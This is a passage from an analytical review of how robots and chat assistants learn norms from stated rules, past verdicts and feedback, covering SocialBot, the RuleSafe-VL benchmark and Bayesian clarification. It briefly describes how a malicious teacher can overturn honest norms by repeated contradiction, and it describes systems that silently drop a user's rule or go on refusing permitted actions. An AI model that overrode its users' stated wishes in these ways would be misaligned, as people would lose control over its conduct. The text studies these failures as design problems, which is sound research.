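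A rule can also fail because the system lacks a fact about the world. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, built SocialBot, a chat assistant that learns what its users like and follows their rules about sharing that information. In one test dialogue, a user called Plato says he likes juice and soda, then adds, "Do not share my preferences about drinks with Socrates." The rule covers soda only if SocialBot has the fact that soda is a drink. If it lacked that fact, and Plato had also given it general permission to share his preferences, it would tell Socrates that Plato likes soda.

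A system can match every word of a statement and still lose some of its meaning. SocialBot checks rules only when it is already considering an action, so it treats "must" as permission. If Karli says, "You must share my health conditions with my children", the rule lets SocialBot answer the children's questions but never prompts it to tell them anything unless they ask.

### A mistaken sentence, or the wrong speaker

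With Olson and Forbus's default numbers, a single unopposed statement has a belief of 0.9 and a plausibility of 1. The midpoint is 0.95, so the system accepts the norm immediately. If the speaker misspoke, or the system missed the word "not", it now holds the opposite of the real norm. One correct statement only balances the evidence, and a second correct statement is needed to reverse the error. Nobody will make either correction unless they notice the error.

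A malicious teacher can use the same arithmetic to overturn an honest statement by contradicting it twice, because the system counts each sentence as separate evidence. In the bus example, the stranger's word also counts for as much as the driver's. Giving the stranger a lower reliability score would help against lies, but it wouldn't represent the driver's authority, since an honest stranger may still have no say over what happens on the bus.

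Ownership claims have the same weakness, because a thief could claim an object just as Baxter's second user did.

SocialBot avoids part of the problem by storing each user's rules separately. Before it shares something about Karli, it checks only what Karli has said, so Jan can't give himself permission. If Karli has said nothing, it doesn't share.

Karli can still contradict herself, and SocialBot has fixed ways to deal with this:

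- If she forbids sharing her medical records and later permits telling her husband about her prescriptions, the permission becomes an exception.
- If she permits something specific and later forbids a broader category that includes it, the prohibition cancels the permission.
- If she permits sharing her records in general but forbids telling her husband about her prescriptions, the prohibition is an exception, whichever she said first.
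- If a permission and a prohibition only partly overlap, the prohibition wins where they do.

The second of these could go wrong if Karli forgot the earlier permission when she stated the broader rule. SocialBot would then withhold information from people she still wanted to have it, though with medical records, withholding too much is better than sharing too much.

Olson and colleagues tested SocialBot on 1,536 artificial dialogues covering the possible kinds of conflict, and it answered correctly in all of them. That is good evidence that the program applies its rules correctly, but the dialogues involved only one action, sharing preferences. The approach also depends on each piece of information belonging to one person. The researchers acknowledge that SocialBot can't weigh several people's norms against each other, which it would need to do for a photograph of two people who disagree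 about sharing it.

### When the norm itself is unjust

Checking who is speaking doesn't help if the people with authority teach an unjust norm. In their 2021 paper, Olson and Forbus give outdated gender standards and racial stereotypes as examples, and admit that their system has no way to criticise what it learns.

Two years later, Olson and Forbus (2023) proposed a defence in *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms*. They gave the system five principles that no teacher can override. Four prohibit harming others, treating them unfairly, restricting their freedom and blocking their access to resources. The fifth requires the system to help others.

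When the system evaluates an action, it first looks for a connection to one of these principles. Its knowledge base contains the facts that a dog is an agent and that kicking an agent harms it, so it concludes that kicking a dog is wrong. It ignores any statements to the contrary. If it finds no connection, it goes by what people have taught it.

To test this, the researchers took 133 descriptions of bad behaviour from studies of moral development and reversed the verdicts. In this "Inverted World", hitting people was obligatory, and so was eating with your fingers. The system should reject the first of these, because hitting is harmful, and accept the second, because table manners are a matter of convention. After removing duplicates, they tested 109 norms:

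| Type of norm | Correct without principles | Correct with principles |
|---|---|---|
| Moral prohibitions (27) | 0 | 27 |
| Moral obligations (7) | 0 | 1 |
| Conventions (75) | 75 | 74 |

The one convention it got wrong was talking back to a teacher, which it classed as harm.

The system can apply a general prohibition to actions nobody has mentioned, because if harming people is wrong, it follows logically that every specific way of harming them is wrong too. It can't do this with a general obligation, since an obligation to help doesn't require every possible kind of help. The system therefore can't infer "share your food" from "help others", and it can't reject a teacher who says that sharing is wrong.

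The results for prohibitions are impressive, but the test favoured the system. The researchers added concepts to the knowledge base by hand when a principle needed them. Where earlier studies disagreed about whether a norm was moral or conventional, they chose the label that fitted their principles. The reversed norms were also obviously wrong. A real unjust norm is more likely to sound like etiquette, such as "Serve the men first". The system would reject that norm only if its knowledge base connected the order of serving to unfairness.

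Absolute principles can also conflict. A surgeon has to cut a patient to help them, so the same act is both obligatory and forbidden. Olson and Forbus argue that such a contradiction is useful because it identifies a real dilemma, but the system still needs a way to decide. Whoever chooses the principles is also teaching the system, and nobody can correct what they teach.

### Written policies with exceptions

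Language models can read much more complicated rules than these systems can, but have trouble working out how the parts fit together. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RuleSafe-VL*, tested ten models that process both text and images on content policies based on those of Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok. A typical policy might ban violent images unless someone posts them to raise awareness. The benchmark has 2,166 posts, each an image with text, and tests the steps in reaching a decision separately.

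| Task | Best model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Identify which conditions a post meets | 69.3 | 91.2 |
| Identify how the conditions affect each other | 64.8 | 86.7 |
| Judge whether there is enough information to decide | 64.5 | 88.9 |
| Decide once the missing context is supplied | 67.1 | 91.5 |
| Decide correctly in every context tested for the same post | 35.4 | 84.2 |

The first four rows give F1 averaged over the possible answers, as a percentage, and the last gives accuracy. The experts answered only a subset of the questions. The models included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.6, and newer ones may do better.

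Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 72.9, for recognising that one condition overrides another, as an exception does. LLaVAGuard-7B, a model trained specifically for safety, scored 0 on this, although it had the highest score, 83.7, for recognising the content that policies regulate. It was very good at identifying a violent image, for example, but could not recognise how an exception changed the way the policy applied to that image.

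In the third task, the model judges only whether it has enough information, so random guessing would score about 50. GPT-5.4 scored 51.7 and Gemini 3.1 scored 38.6. This ability matters especially for exceptions, because a model that can't tell why someone posted an image shouldn't decide whether the exception for raising awareness applies.

Making the rules clearer helped only a little. When Lu and colleagues gave the models a breakdown of each policy into its conditions and the relations between them, the largest gain on this task was 5.5 points, and only GPT-5.4 got worse, by 3.8 points.

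## How is a stated rule narrowed or subtracted to fit past cases?

People rarely spell out exceptions when they talk to a household robot. Ann may say "Don't touch my stuff!" although she has often let the robot move her empty mug. Tan and colleagues' 2019 system looks for the missing exceptions in its past cases. It narrows a stated prohibition to fit those cases before storing it. It narrows a stated permission in the same way, then subtracts the result from the prohibitions it already has, and it never widens either kind of rule beyond what the speaker said.

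### Why narrow a rule but never widen it?

Tan and colleagues assume that people leave out conditions that the context supplies. For example, "Don't touch my stuff!" may mean "Don't touch my stuff while I'm using it." They also assume that people don't name something narrower than they mean.

They justify both assumptions with Paul Grice's maxims of quantity and relevance. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* explains, the maxim of quantity is to give as much information as the conversation requires and no more, and the other maxim is to be relevant. In one of Grice's examples, a driver low on petrol hears that there is a station around the corner. The remark would be pointless if the station were shut, so the driver infers that it is open.

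The same reasoning works for Ann. She would have no reason to say "my" if she meant everyone's things, so the robot should keep that word. She can leave out "while I'm using it" if that is already obvious to the robot.

But the maxim of quantity also requires Ann to say enough, so she ought to mention any exception she has in mind that the robot couldn't guess. Her silence therefore justifies an extra condition only when the context makes that condition obvious to both her and the robot. The 2019 system adds any condition that fits its past cases, whether or not Ann knows about them. If Blake let the robot move Ann's mug while she was on holiday, she can't have been relying on that case when she chose her words.

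People often say something narrower than they mean. "Don't put that mug on the piano" also covers a wet glass. Wilson (2003) points out in *Relevance and lexical pragmatics* that people use brand names such as Kleenex for any tissue. A robot told not to throw away the Kleenex should therefore spare the supermarket's own brand too. People also use times loosely. In one of Wilson's examples, a student with several lectures to attend is told that one runs from five to six. The student doesn't mind if it starts a few minutes late, but does mind if it starts early. Similarly, if Ann asks a robot not to vacuum between five and six because she has a call, it should wait if the call overruns.

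Wilson argues against the linguist Stephen Levinson, who holds that listeners look by default for the most specific interpretation that fits the speaker's point. She says people broaden words as readily as they narrow them, so it isn't clear why narrowing should be the default. She also objects that a preference for specific readings doesn't tell the listener which one to choose. The word "bird" suggests one kind of bird when the speaker describes it perching on a gardener's spade and another when the speaker calls it delicious at Christmas. The robot has the same problem with Ann's "stuff", which could mean the things she is using, the things on her desk or the things she would hate to lose.

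Lawmakers also sometimes name only common examples of what a rule covers. *Bava Kamma 54a-b* (2016), a short commentary on a passage of the Talmud, discusses a biblical law about an ox or a donkey that falls into a pit. The Mishna, an early collection of Jewish law, applies the law to every animal because it treats the ox and the donkey as only the most common examples. It reads the duty to return a lost ox or donkey in the same way. A robot that could only narrow its instructions could not extend that duty to a lost goat.

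Whether a detail limits a rule or illustrates it depends on why the speaker mentioned it. "My" separates Ann's things from other people's, so it is probably a limit. The piano rule mentions "that mug" because the robot happened to be holding a mug. Grice's maxims are compatible with both readings, because mentioning the object at hand is relevant. They support keeping "my", but not a general ban on widening.

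Ann may also have said "my" because she has no authority over Blake's things, so a norm against touching other people's belongings may still exist. Tan and colleagues accept this. They argue only that the robot shouldn't infer that norm from Ann's sentence, though it can still learn it from cases.

The policy is also riskier for prohibitions than for permissions. The 2019 system allows whatever no rule forbids, so if it reads a prohibition too narrowly, it does things it shouldn't, whereas reading a permission too narrowly only means it leaves some rubbish on the table.

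### Narrowing a stated prohibition

The procedure for a stated prohibition uses the current rules, the past cases, the new rule and a threshold. It has four steps:

1. Check whether the current rules already forbid everything the new rule would forbid. If they do, stop.
2. Define a score for any version of the rule, which is the number of allowing cases it would wrongly forbid. Cases with an uncertain owner count as fractions.
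3. Start from the new rule as stated and add conditions by beam search, as the system does when it learns from cases, to find the version with the lowest score.
4. If that score is below the threshold, add this version to the rules and delete any rules that have become redundant. Otherwise, add nothing.

The search can only add conditions to the rule. It cannot drop "owned by Ann" or replace it with "owned by anyone", so the method cannot widen the rule.

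Suppose the robot has three past cases about touching Ann's things when she says "Don't touch my stuff!" It has no rules about touching yet and knows for certain what belongs to her. It also has a condition, `inUse`, for whether somebody is using an object. (That condition is made up for the example. Tan and colleagues don't list it in their vocabulary.)

| Past case | Verdict | Does `forbid touch if ownedBy Ann` cover it? | Does it still with `and inUse` added? |
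|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's mug, idle | Allowed | Yes, wrongly | No |
| Ann's scissors, idle | Allowed | Yes, wrongly | No |
| Ann's laptop, in use | Forbidden | Yes | Yes |

As stated, the rule covers two allowing cases, so its score is 2. Adding `inUse` brings the score down to 0, and the system stores:

`forbid touch if ownedBy Ann and inUse`

If Ann meant "while I'm using it", this is an excellent result, because she stated the rule in four words and the robot worked out the rest from three cases.

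The result is also partly luck. The score counts only the allowing cases, so the laptop does not affect it. When the system learns from a new case, the search has to keep that case covered. A general statement comes with no such case, and the printed procedure passes "None" in its place. Any version of Ann's rule that leaves out the mug and the scissors therefore scores zero. "Don't touch Ann's green things" scores zero even if she owns nothing green, in which case the rule would forbid nothing the robot has ever seen.

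Tan and colleagues describe the goal of rule learning as covering as many forbidding cases and as few allowing ones as possible. The score for stated prohibitions measures only how few allowing cases a rule covers. If the system also required the narrowed rule to cover at least one forbidding case, the laptop would rule out "green". This requirement wouldn't help if Ann's only past cases were the mug and the scissors. The system would then need to prefer the version that keeps the most of what she said.

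The printed procedure doesn't show how the search chooses between versions with the same score. Presumably it picks the one with fewer conditions, because otherwise it might narrow a rule that no past case contradicts. That would keep a new rule about Blake's things, on which the robot has no cases, from being narrowed, but it wouldn't help with the rule about Ann's things, because "in use" and "green" are one condition each.

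Ann's statement can also disappear because an existing rule makes it redundant. Suppose the robot had already generalised from the laptop to `forbid touch if inUse`, which forbids touching anything that somebody is using. Ann's statement also covers her idle things, so the system doesn't stop at the first step. But once the system has narrowed her statement to things in use, the existing rule already covers it, so the robot's rules don't change.

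### When the right condition is missing

If the vocabulary has no condition for "in use", the search can only use other conditions that separate the cases. If the mug and the scissors are white and the laptop is black, the system can store `forbid touch if ownedBy Ann and isColored black`. It would then leave her black umbrella alone even when she isn't using it, but take white headphones she is wearing. Nothing in the system would reveal the mistake, because the rule fits every past case.

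Accidents like this are common when cases are few. In Tan and colleagues' simulations, each block had one of four colours, chosen at random. Two allowing cases use up at most two of the four colours, so there is always a colour condition that scores zero. Requiring the rule to cover the laptop as well makes an accidental fit less likely, but only slowly. The chance that the laptop's colour differs from those of n allowed objects is:

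P(colour fits by accident) = (3/4)ⁿ

With two allowed objects, this chance is 9/16, or about 56%. With ten, it is still 5.6%. If the robot records five irrelevant properties of this kind, the chance that at least one fits is about 25%.

A small vocabulary causes a different problem. If the robot could record only who owns an object, no condition would separate Ann's mug from her laptop. The score would stay at 2, and with a threshold of 2 or less, the system would discard her rule. The printed procedure has no step for telling her, so she would have good reason to think the robot had understood, while it kept touching her things.

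When a robot has more conditions it can use to narrow rules, it discards fewer rules but finds more narrowed versions that fit past cases by accident. Suppose a robot is told "Don't pick up anything in the kitchen", but people have previously let it pick up a plate and a cup there. Both past cases contradict the instruction. With few conditions, the robot drops the instruction, but with more, it may narrow it to a ban on picking up green things in the kitchen. This is arguably worse, because nobody stated that rule and no past case supports it.

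Uncertainty about owners can distort a stated rule too. If people have let the robot touch 20 pens, each with a 5% chance of being Ann's, those chances add up to one full counterexample to her rule. The system may then narrow the rule, or drop it, because of pens that mostly belong to other people.

### Narrowing and subtracting a stated permission

The system handles a stated permission much as it handles a stated prohibition, with the roles reversed. It counts the past cases where an action was forbidden but the permission would allow it, then adds conditions to the permission to lower that count. If the count stays at or above the threshold, the system ignores the permission. Otherwise, it subtracts the narrowed permission from each of its prohibitions in turn.

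Suppose the robot has the rule `forbid trash if ownedBy any`, and someone tells it, "You may throw away red things." A past case gets in the way, because Ann once stopped the robot from throwing away a red folder of hers that was on her desk, outside the area where the bins are. The permission as stated covers the folder, so it scores 1. Adding a condition for the bin area takes the folder out and brings the score to 0:

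`allow trash if isColored red and inArea bins`

The system subtracts this from the existing rule. An owned object stays off limits if it isn't red or if it isn't in the bin area, so the remainder is two prohibitions:

`forbid trash if ownedBy any and not isColored red`

`forbid trash if ownedBy any and not inArea bins`

| Object | Under the permission as stated | After narrowing and subtracting |
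|---|---|---|
| Blake's red carton, in the bin area | Allowed | Allowed |
| Blake's blue carton, in the bin area | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Ann's red folder, on her desk | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Blake's red flyer, on his desk | Allowed | Forbidden |

Keeping the folder is probably right, since Ann had objected to losing it. It is harder to defend keeping the flyer, which the speaker's words cover and nobody has ever objected to throwing away. A single verdict about a folder was enough to rule out throwing away any owned red object outside the bin area. This errs on the side of caution, so the likely result is an untidy desk.

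The search could also have narrowed the permission to "red things that don't belong to Ann" or "red things that nobody owns", which both score zero. With the second version, the robot would go on refusing exactly what it refused before, because the existing rule only applied to things that somebody owns. The system would still complete every step without an error.

The maxim of relevance, which Tan and colleagues use to defend their approach, also creates a problem for it. Suppose the robot is holding Ann's red folder and tells her that it may not throw it away. She replies, "You may throw away red things." Her reply is relevant only if it covers the folder in the robot's hand. But the system narrows the permission to exclude that folder because of her earlier verdict on it, so the robot refuses again.

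To avoid this, the system would have to treat her reply as both a general permission and a new verdict on the folder, much as it did with the prohibition in "No Baxter, that's mine!"

The permission procedure, as printed, removes rules from a list and adds new ones while looping over that same list. In Python, whose syntax it follows, this can make the loop skip entries. If two separate prohibitions both covered a red carton, the system might make an exception to one and miss the other, so the carton would remain off limits. A reimplementation can avoid this by looping over a copy of the list, and the researchers' own program may well do that.

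### What the system forgets

After narrowing a stated rule, the system stores only the narrowed version. Suppose it has turned "Don't touch my stuff!" into a rule about things in use, and Ann later stops the robot from touching her idle diary. Her original words covered the diary, but the system can't go back to them because it no longer has them. If it searches for a new rule, it starts from one with no conditions, as it does after any forbidding case, and may arrive at a rule about books.

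A permission leaves even less behind. The system uses it to cut back existing prohibitions and then keeps no record of it, so the order of two statements can change the result. Say the robot has no past cases about Ann's things:

| Order of statements | May the robot touch Ann's red pen? |
|---|---|
| "Don't touch my stuff." Then: "You may touch my red things." | Yes |
| "You may touch my red things." Then: "Don't touch my stuff." | No |

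In the second row, the permission arrives when there is no prohibition to subtract it from, so it has no effect, and the later prohibition covers everything. Ann may want this. SocialBot, the chat assistant that follows its users' privacy rules, also lets a later, broader prohibition cancel a specific permission, but its designers chose this as a policy. The 2019 system does it because its database stores verdicts on particular objects but not general permissions.

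A casual verdict on one mug can therefore outlast a general permission that Ann stated carefully. Few people would think to do so, but she could protect the permission by letting the robot touch one red object before she states the prohibition. The system would then count that verdict as a case when it narrowed the prohibition.

### When the speaker has changed her mind

Suppose that Ann let the robot move her mug and scissors in the spring when she wasn't using them, and in the summer it dropped the mug. She says, "Don't touch my stuff!" and this time she means all of it, including the things she isn't using.

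| | Ann leaves out an obvious condition | Ann withdraws her earlier permission |
|---|---|---|
| Her words | "Don't touch my stuff!" | "Don't touch my stuff!" |
| Past cases | Mug and scissors allowed, laptop forbidden | Mug and scissors allowed, laptop forbidden |
| What she means | Don't touch my things while I'm using them | Don't touch my things at all |
| What the system stores | Don't touch Ann's things while they are in use | Don't touch Ann's things while they are in use |

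The system gets the same words and the same cases both times, so it stores the same rule, and that rule is wrong in the second column. This is the method's most serious weakness because even a perfect search or a larger vocabulary wouldn't fix it. A different threshold wouldn't help either, since the system applies the threshold only after narrowing the rule. To tell the two situations apart, the robot needs information that the procedure doesn't use, such as how old the cases are or what happened to the mug just before Ann spoke.

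Ann will find it hard to correct the system. If she repeats herself, it runs the same search and gets the same answer. If she adds "even when I'm not using it", the natural translation is `forbid touch if ownedBy Ann and not inUse`. That rule covers the mug and the scissors, but touching them was allowed in past cases, so the system narrows the rule by some other property or drops it.

In conversation, a speaker can cancel an inference of Grice's kind, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. The person who mentioned the petrol station could have added, "but I don't know whether it is open", and the driver would have stopped assuming that it was. Tan and colleagues take from Grice the idea that a listener may fill in what a speaker leaves out, but in their procedure no wording of a general rule can cancel what the system has filled in.

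Ann can change the cases. If she tells the robot not to touch the mug and then not to touch the scissors, and these verdicts replace the old ones, no case contradicts her general statement. This is a small nuisance with two objects, but with fifty she would have to go through them all, because a single remaining case that allows touching an object is enough to make the system narrow her rule again.

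Some of those cases may be the robot's own predictions rather than Ann's verdicts, if it stores uncorrected predictions as cases, as it did in the collecting and throwing-away tasks. When Ann told it to leave her things alone, it would then narrow her rule to fit its own guesses.

Permissions can go wrong in the same way. Ann may have protected the red folder because its project was still running. If the project ends and she says that the robot may throw away red things, the robot still keeps the folder and Blake's flyer because of the old verdict.

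A less drastic way to respect past verdicts is to keep Ann's prohibition exactly as she stated it and treat the verdicts on the mug and the scissors as two individual exceptions. The system could do this because it already checks its stored verdicts before it acts. If Ann had meant "while I'm using it", the robot would be too cautious about her idle stapler until she said otherwise. If she had changed her mind, it would be wrong about two objects and right about everything else she owns. This approach seems better for a prohibition. It would be less useful if the robot had hundreds of verdicts with an obvious pattern, such as permission to touch every idle thing Ann owns.

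The robot could also ask. Huber and colleagues suggest clarification questions when their robot has too little evidence about who owns an object, for instance because somebody borrowed it or handled it only briefly. *Whose Is This?* (2026) combines guesses about ownership with questions guided by the robot's uncertainty. Both use questions to identify owners, but questions would work at least as well for finding the scope of a rule. Asking Ann "Even when you're not using it?" would be enough to separate her two possible meanings, and the robot can ask as soon as it finds that her words conflict with two past cases.

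### No measurement of the two together

A major aim of the 2019 system was to combine the two kinds of learning. Futurism quoted Scassellati as saying that combining explicit rules with experience may be easy for people but is much more challenging for robots. Yet Tan and colleagues never measured how well their system learns norms when it has both. Their simulated tests of norm learning included no stated rules. Baxter's filmed response to "No Baxter, that's mine!" does combine a statement with a verdict, but the statement and the verdict agreed.

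The researchers write that with both sources, performance "can be expected to be even better". This is a prediction, and their only numerical test with stated rules doesn't support it, because it measured something else. In that test, the system learned the owners of half the blocks, along with verdicts on them, and then had to predict who owned the other half:

| Condition | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
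| No use of rules to infer owners | 0.904 | 0.757 |
| Rules learned from verdicts | 0.897 | 0.747 |
| Rules given from the start | 0.896 | 0.744 |

The three results are almost the same. Tan and colleagues explain that inferring owners from rules couldn't help much here, because the system received the true owners together with the verdicts. They wanted to check that the parts of the system don't interfere with each other, and the results are good evidence that they don't. But the given rules were exactly right and arrived before any verdicts, so there were no past cases to narrow them with, and the experiment didn't test the step that causes all the trouble in Ann's office.

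Under the printed procedures, telling the robot the right rule may not remove a wrong one it has learned from cases, so their reason for optimism, that a person can correct the robot this way, is only partly right. Suppose the robot has wrongly concluded that it may not throw away red things, when the real rule is that it may not throw away things someone owns. When a person states the real rule, the system adds it but keeps the wrong one, because it deletes only redundant rules, and a ban on throwing away red things still covers red objects that nobody owns. The robot now correctly protects Blake's blue carton but still refuses to throw away an unowned red can.

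If the wrong rule is broader still, the correction has no effect. When a robot believes it may not throw anything away, that rule already covers everything the real rule forbids, so the robot stops at the first step and discards what the person said. To fix either mistake, the person would also have to state a permission, such as "You may throw away things that nobody owns." Subtracting that permission from the ban on red things leaves a ban on things that are red and owned, which the real rule already covers.

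Stating a true prohibition can therefore help the robot recognise more of the forbidden actions, which raises its recall. It can't remove false prohibitions, so the robot may be just as restrictive as before in places where nobody minds. The rules the system learned from a quarter of the blocks were inaccurate enough that statements could have helped a lot. How much they would have helped depends on whether missed or false prohibitions were more common, and the paper doesn't report precision and recall separately.

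A proper test would compare how well three robots learn the same hidden rule, one from cases alone, one from a statement alone and one from both. The statements would need to be as loose as "Don't touch my stuff!", because a statement that already matches the hidden rule needs no narrowing. In some trials, the speaker should have changed her mind since giving the earlier verdicts. The robot with only the statement might well do best in those trials, because it has no outdated cases to narrow the rule with.

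## Can the statement and the cases be weighed as evidence of one norm?

Suppose Ann lets a robot move her mug and later tells it, "Don't touch my stuff!" The robot can treat her words and her past verdicts as evidence of the norm she holds now, without having to narrow her words to fit the mug. Olson and colleagues similarly distinguish what people say about a norm from the norm they believe in. If Karli tells SocialBot not to share her medical records, it can only estimate whether she minds her mother knowing about her prescriptions, because she may be happy with that and not have thought to mention it.

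A Bayesian learner makes such estimates with probabilities. It considers several possible norms and calculates the following for each:

P(norm | sentence, verdicts) ∝ P(norm) × P(sentence | norm) × P(verdict 1 | norm) × P(verdict 2 | norm) × …

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". After multiplying the factors, the learner divides each result by the total so the probabilities add up to 1.

P(norm) is the prior, the probability of the norm before the learner heard or saw anything. P(sentence | norm) is the chance that this person would say this sentence if she held that norm. It is high if the sentence is a natural way to express the norm and low if she would probably have put it differently. Each remaining factor is the chance that she would have given one of the past verdicts if she held that norm. These chances are rarely 0 or 1, because people make exceptions and robots sometimes mishear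 what people say.

Olson and Forbus's Dempster–Shafer method also combines statements as evidence, but it gives each one the same support, whereas here the support depends on what else the speaker might have said.

### Ann's sentence in numbers

Suppose the robot considers three norms that Ann might hold. The figures are only illustrative.

| | Never touch my things | Don't touch them while I'm using them | Idle things were fine until today, but touch nothing from now on |
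|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Chance that she allows touching the idle mug | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Chance that she allows touching the idle scissors | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Chance that she says "Don't touch my stuff!" | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Product | 0.0011 | 0.1083 | 0.0812 |
| Probability after dividing by the total | 1% | 57% | 43% |

The two permissions nearly rule out the first norm, although it had the highest prior. The sentence fits the third norm better than the second, because someone who only minds while she is using her things would often say so. But the third norm had a low prior, so the second remains slightly more probable. Ann's refusal to let the robot touch her laptop while she was using it makes no difference, since it was about equally likely under all three norms.

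The 2019 system would store the second norm and discard the third, whereas this calculation gives a 43% chance that Ann has changed her mind. More old permissions wouldn't change the relative probability of the two norms, because both predict them equally well.

Her exact words now matter too. Suppose she had said, "From now on, don't touch my stuff!" If that sentence has a probability of 0.05 under the first two norms and 0.9 under the third, the third norm's probability rises to about 82%. If "from now on" were a separate remark with the same probabilities, both remarks would count as evidence and the figure would be 93%. The 2019 system can't use these words because it can't represent norms that involve time.

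### When is it worth asking?

At 57% to 43%, the robot should probably ask Ann whether she minds even when she isn't using her things. Whether it should depends on what a mistake costs. Let's say that touching something against her wishes costs 10, leaving something she would have let it move costs 2, and asking costs 1. For one idle mug, the expected costs are:

- touch it: 0.43 × 10 = 4.3
- leave it: 0.57 × 2 = 1.1
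- ask, then do what she says: 1

For one mug, asking is only slightly better than leaving it alone. But the answer also applies to the next mug, and over ten mugs the robot would lose about 11 by leaving them and still only 1 by asking. If she had said "from now on", the robot would lose less than 0.4 by leaving one mug, so it wouldn't be worth interrupting her.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built a language-model assistant that makes this kind of comparison. The assistant generates several guesses about what the user might want, simulates how the user would answer a question in each case, and estimates how much the answer would improve its actions. It asks only if that improvement outweighs the trouble of asking. Tan, who led the work on the 2019 robot, is also an author of this paper.

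In a test of planning household tasks, it reached preference satisfaction rates of 56–59%, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did about 6% better than an assistant that always asked. A language model played the users, so we don't know whether real people would answer as helpfully. Ordinary reasoning models did worse, and generally asked for clarification less often when given more reasoning effort.

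When users could easily correct the assistant afterwards, asking first was often no better than acting. A robot could likewise act without asking by reaching slowly for Ann's mug while she is watching, so that she can stop it. It shouldn't do this with anything it might destroy, or when she is out of the room.

A simpler policy is to ask whenever uncertainty is high. The robot in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) asks when its uncertainty about a person's goal outweighs the disruption of asking. This policy can lead to pointless questions. If the robot were split evenly between "never touch my things" and "touch nothing from now on", it would be very uncertain, but both norms forbid exactly the same things today.

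The way researchers score a robot's questions can also hide how serious its mistakes are. *PACT* (2026) divides a robot's accuracy by 1 plus the number of questions it asks per step. A robot that never asks and is right 70% of the time scores 0.7, while one that asks at every step and is always right scores 0.5. That penalty is sensible for questions about minor matters, but the measure gives a ruined photograph the same weight as a mug left on the table.

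Questions also have to be easy to answer. In *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain*, Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026) point out that hard questions can bring wrong or uncertain answers, which lead to more questions. Ann can easily answer "Even when you're not using it?", but she would struggle to choose between three formal rules. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) is instead about training assistants to clarify without asking for more effort than users choose to give.

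### A new norm or an unknown fact?

Bayesian reasoning also helps with the can that was probably nobody's, where a "no" could mean that the can has an unknown owner or that an unknown norm applies. Tan and colleagues write that a system should ideally infer rules and owners together, but theirs chooses between the two explanations by checking whether more than 10% of verdicts conflict with its rules.

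Let c be the chance that something other than ownership would make throwing the can away forbidden. If people always forbid throwing away owned things, and the other reason is independent of ownership, Bayes' rule gives:

P(owned | forbidden) = P(owned) / (P(owned) + (1 − P(owned)) × c)

The 2019 system in effect takes c from the rules it already has. With only the rule about owned things, c is 0, so a single "no" made the robot certain that Alexis owned the can. If the robot allows a 10% chance of some other reason, the same "no" raises the chance of ownership from 20% to only about 71% (0.2 / 0.28).

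The difference grows when people stop the robot repeatedly. Suppose the other possible reason is a norm against throwing away full cans. The robot initially gives that norm a 10% chance. People then stop it from throwing away three full cans, each with an independent 20% chance of having an owner.

| Full cans forbidden so far | Chance of a norm about full cans | Chance that each of those cans has an owner |
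|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 20% (any can) |
| One | 36% | 71% |
| Two | 74% | 41% |
| Three | 93% | 25% |

After the first can, the better explanation is that the can has an owner. By the third, a single norm behind all the verdicts is much more likely than three cans that each happen to have an owner, so the robot can mostly stop suspecting that the first can has one. With fifty verdicts in its database, the 2019 system would have assigned an owner to all three cans and would need three more conflicts before it looked for another rule.

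### Learning from instruction and feedback together

People usually teach in more than one way. In *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* (2022), Rosen, Hsiung, Chi and Malle found that people who taught norms to a simulated robot both told it what to do and evaluated what it did, choosing between the two based on how expert the robot seemed and how well it was learning. Chi and Malle (2023), in *When People Teach a Robot, They Systematically Choose Their Strategies*, add that people's growing trust in the robot also affects the choice. In *Calibrated Human-Robot Teaching*, which used a simulated healthcare setting, 89.5% of teachers used both methods.

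*Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback* (Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) represents norms as a reward function, which assigns a score to each situation, and describes one algorithm that adjusts the function after either kind of teaching. A robot crosses a grid of 50 coloured squares and has to learn which colour is the goal and which colours are off limits. It starts with a guess about the reward for each colour and uses it to work out the probability of taking each action in each square, written π(action | square).

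- After an instruction, it changes the rewards to make π higher for the action the teacher named.
- After an evaluation with score f, it changes them to reduce −f × log π for the action it just took. A positive score makes the action more likely and a negative score makes it less likely.

Instructions and evaluations therefore change the same estimates, so the learner doesn't need separate procedures like those in the 2019 system. The robot best balanced reaching the goal against avoiding forbidden squares when its teacher gave instructions 70% of the time and evaluations 30%, though the exact mix made only a modest difference. The teachers were programs that chose between the two at random. People choose more deliberately, and a learner could use their choice as evidence too, since a teacher who starts giving instructions may think the robot hasn't understood.

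Each instruction in this version covers one action in one square, so it is much narrower than "Don't touch my stuff!" *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* comes closer to general rules. Its robot learned faster and performed better when teachers could say which rooms were acceptable instead of evaluating each step inside a room.

The method also uses likelihoods without a prior over norms, which would matter in Ann's case. The evidence alone favours a change of mind over "not while I'm using them" by three to one, and "not while I'm using them" comes out ahead only because of the prior.

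More recent work uses language and demonstrations to clarify each other. In an example from *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025), a person guides a robot arm around a laptop and says only "Stay away." The movement could mean that the arm should avoid the laptop or that it should stay near the person, and the words could refer to the table, the laptop or the person. A language model compares the movement with the shortest path and completes the instruction as "Stay away from the laptop." It also lists which details matter, and training then penalises the robot's reward function for depending on any others. An earlier method without this penalty needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations.

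Given deliberately vague instructions, the language model usually suggested just one meaning per instruction (1.12 on average), and its suggestions included the right meaning only 76.4% of the time. A Bayesian learner would keep the other meanings and their probabilities, which it needs in order to decide when to ask. Hwang and colleagues suggest adding explicit estimates of uncertainty.

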